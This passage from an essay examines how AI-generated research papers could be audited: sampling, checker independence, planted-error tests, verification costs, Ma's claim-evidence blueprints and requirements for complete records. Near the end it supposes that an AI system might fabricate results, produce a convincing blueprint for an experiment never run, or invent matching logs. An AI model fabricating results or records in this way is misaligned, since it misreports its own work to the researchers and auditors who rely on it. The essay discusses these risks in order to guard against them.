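However, a developer can keep a version of an AI system fixed, which nobody can do with a human research group. An auditor could test 100 papers written by that version before its release, and the result would remain relevant for as long as people used the version on similar problems. Each paper would have to state which version produced it.

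The pool of AI papers that can be sampled for checking is often incomplete. *Beyond the Text* (2026) set out to audit 188 projects by automated research agents, but 92 lacked the evidence for a reliable check, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. If 20% of the other 96 had a serious fault, the rate for all 188 could be between 10% and 59%. Leaving out failed runs that never became papers doesn't bias the failure rate among published papers, but it can hide how many attempts the system needed to get a good result.

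Undisclosed AI authorship also makes the sampling frame incomplete. If only careful authors admit that AI did most of the work, a sample of declared AI papers will make AI papers look more reliable than they are. An editor can avoid this by sampling from all submissions, but the overall rate of faulty papers would then change with the mix. Suppose 30% of AI papers and 10% of other papers are faulty. If AI's share of submissions rose from 40% to 60%, the overall rate would rise from 18% to 22%, although neither group had got worse.

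Choosing papers at random should be easier with AI checkers than it was for SCORE's teams, because an agent can attempt any paper it is given. Some papers would still drop out of the sample because their files are missing.

Keeping the checker independent of the author is harder. An AI checker may miss the same errors as the author, and using a model from another company only partly solves this. Authors can also run a well-known checker themselves and revise until the paper passes. Suppose 20% of papers are faulty and the checker catches 60% of the faulty ones. If every author fixes whatever it finds, the share of faulty papers will fall from 20% to 8%, but an audit with the same checker will find none of them, so it will no longer measure how good the papers are.

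Auditors can measure a checker's detection rate by planting errors in papers. In one test that Udell cites, the best model located only 39% of 713 planted errors, even with ten guesses per paper. Auditors could plant new kinds of error each year, change the checker without notice, and have people examine a small random share of the papers it passed.

If an AI system's version and instructions are available, an auditor can also give it the same question ten times and see how often it reaches the same conclusion, a test that is not possible with human authors. At the FARS price of $1,120 per paper, ten runs would cost about $11,200. Disagreement among the runs would show that the published conclusion depended partly on chance, but agreement would not prove it correct, since all ten could share a mistake.

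### Cheaper checks and costlier papers

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, argues that checking is now a central bottleneck. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough work to keep out many unreliable ones. AI has made writing much easier without making checking equally easy, so Ma expects unreliable papers to accumulate. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, survey AI tools for every stage of research and also conclude that output is growing faster than the ability to verify it.

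Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. *Paper mills*, which produce papers for sale, can keep using unreliable systems, and somebody has to pay for a separate check of every paper.

Udell is more hopeful that AI can help checking catch up. Agents can do the patient technical work that referees rarely have time for, and a journal could commission one audit instead of leaving each reader to repeat it. Udell proposes starting with papers whose authors agree to take part. The agents would supply evidence and open questions but no score, and authors could respond before anyone else saw the findings. Many journals in Udell's field forbid reviewers from giving confidential manuscripts to AI, so wider use would require new rules.

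This disagreement is partly about cost. According to Ma, checking is sustainable only while the cost per check, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what the research community can afford. If output doubles every two years and the budget stays the same, the cost per check has to halve every two years to maintain coverage. The cost of comparing papers with code and logs may well fall that quickly, and in Into the Unknown this comparison already took only 3% as long as writing the papers. The cost of replication with new participants or animals almost certainly won't fall that quickly. The gap between output and checking is therefore likely to narrow for faults that can be found in the records, and to widen for false claims that are accurately reported.

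Even the first part of this forecast needs testing at scale. Udell notes that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, gave 22,977 papers an additional AI review. However, Udell found no system that reruns an entire conference's experiments.

Ma proposes that authors submit a *blueprint* with each paper, which is a diagram of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links to show which parts support or contradict others. In the tutoring example, the claim that tutoring raised scores would link to the table of results and to the assumption that pupils who dropped out resembled those who stayed. The author would make the blueprint once, and every later checker would spend less time reconstructing the argument. Auditors could also pick links at random to check. Ma has built a prototype. However, an AI system could produce a convincing blueprint for an experiment that was never run, so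 auditors would still have to compare the blueprint with the records.

Briggs suggests that authors state which future data would best test their claim, so that other researchers could run the test as soon as the data appeared. Scarce replication money could go to untested claims that influential papers cite, or to claims on which informed forecasters disagree. Briggs opposes simply charging authors for review, because much of the new research may be good and a fee would discourage that too.

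Requiring complete records would be a more selective way to make bad papers harder to produce. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. An AI system that really did the work could save these with almost no extra effort. A system that invented its results would also have to invent records that matched both those results and a rerun.
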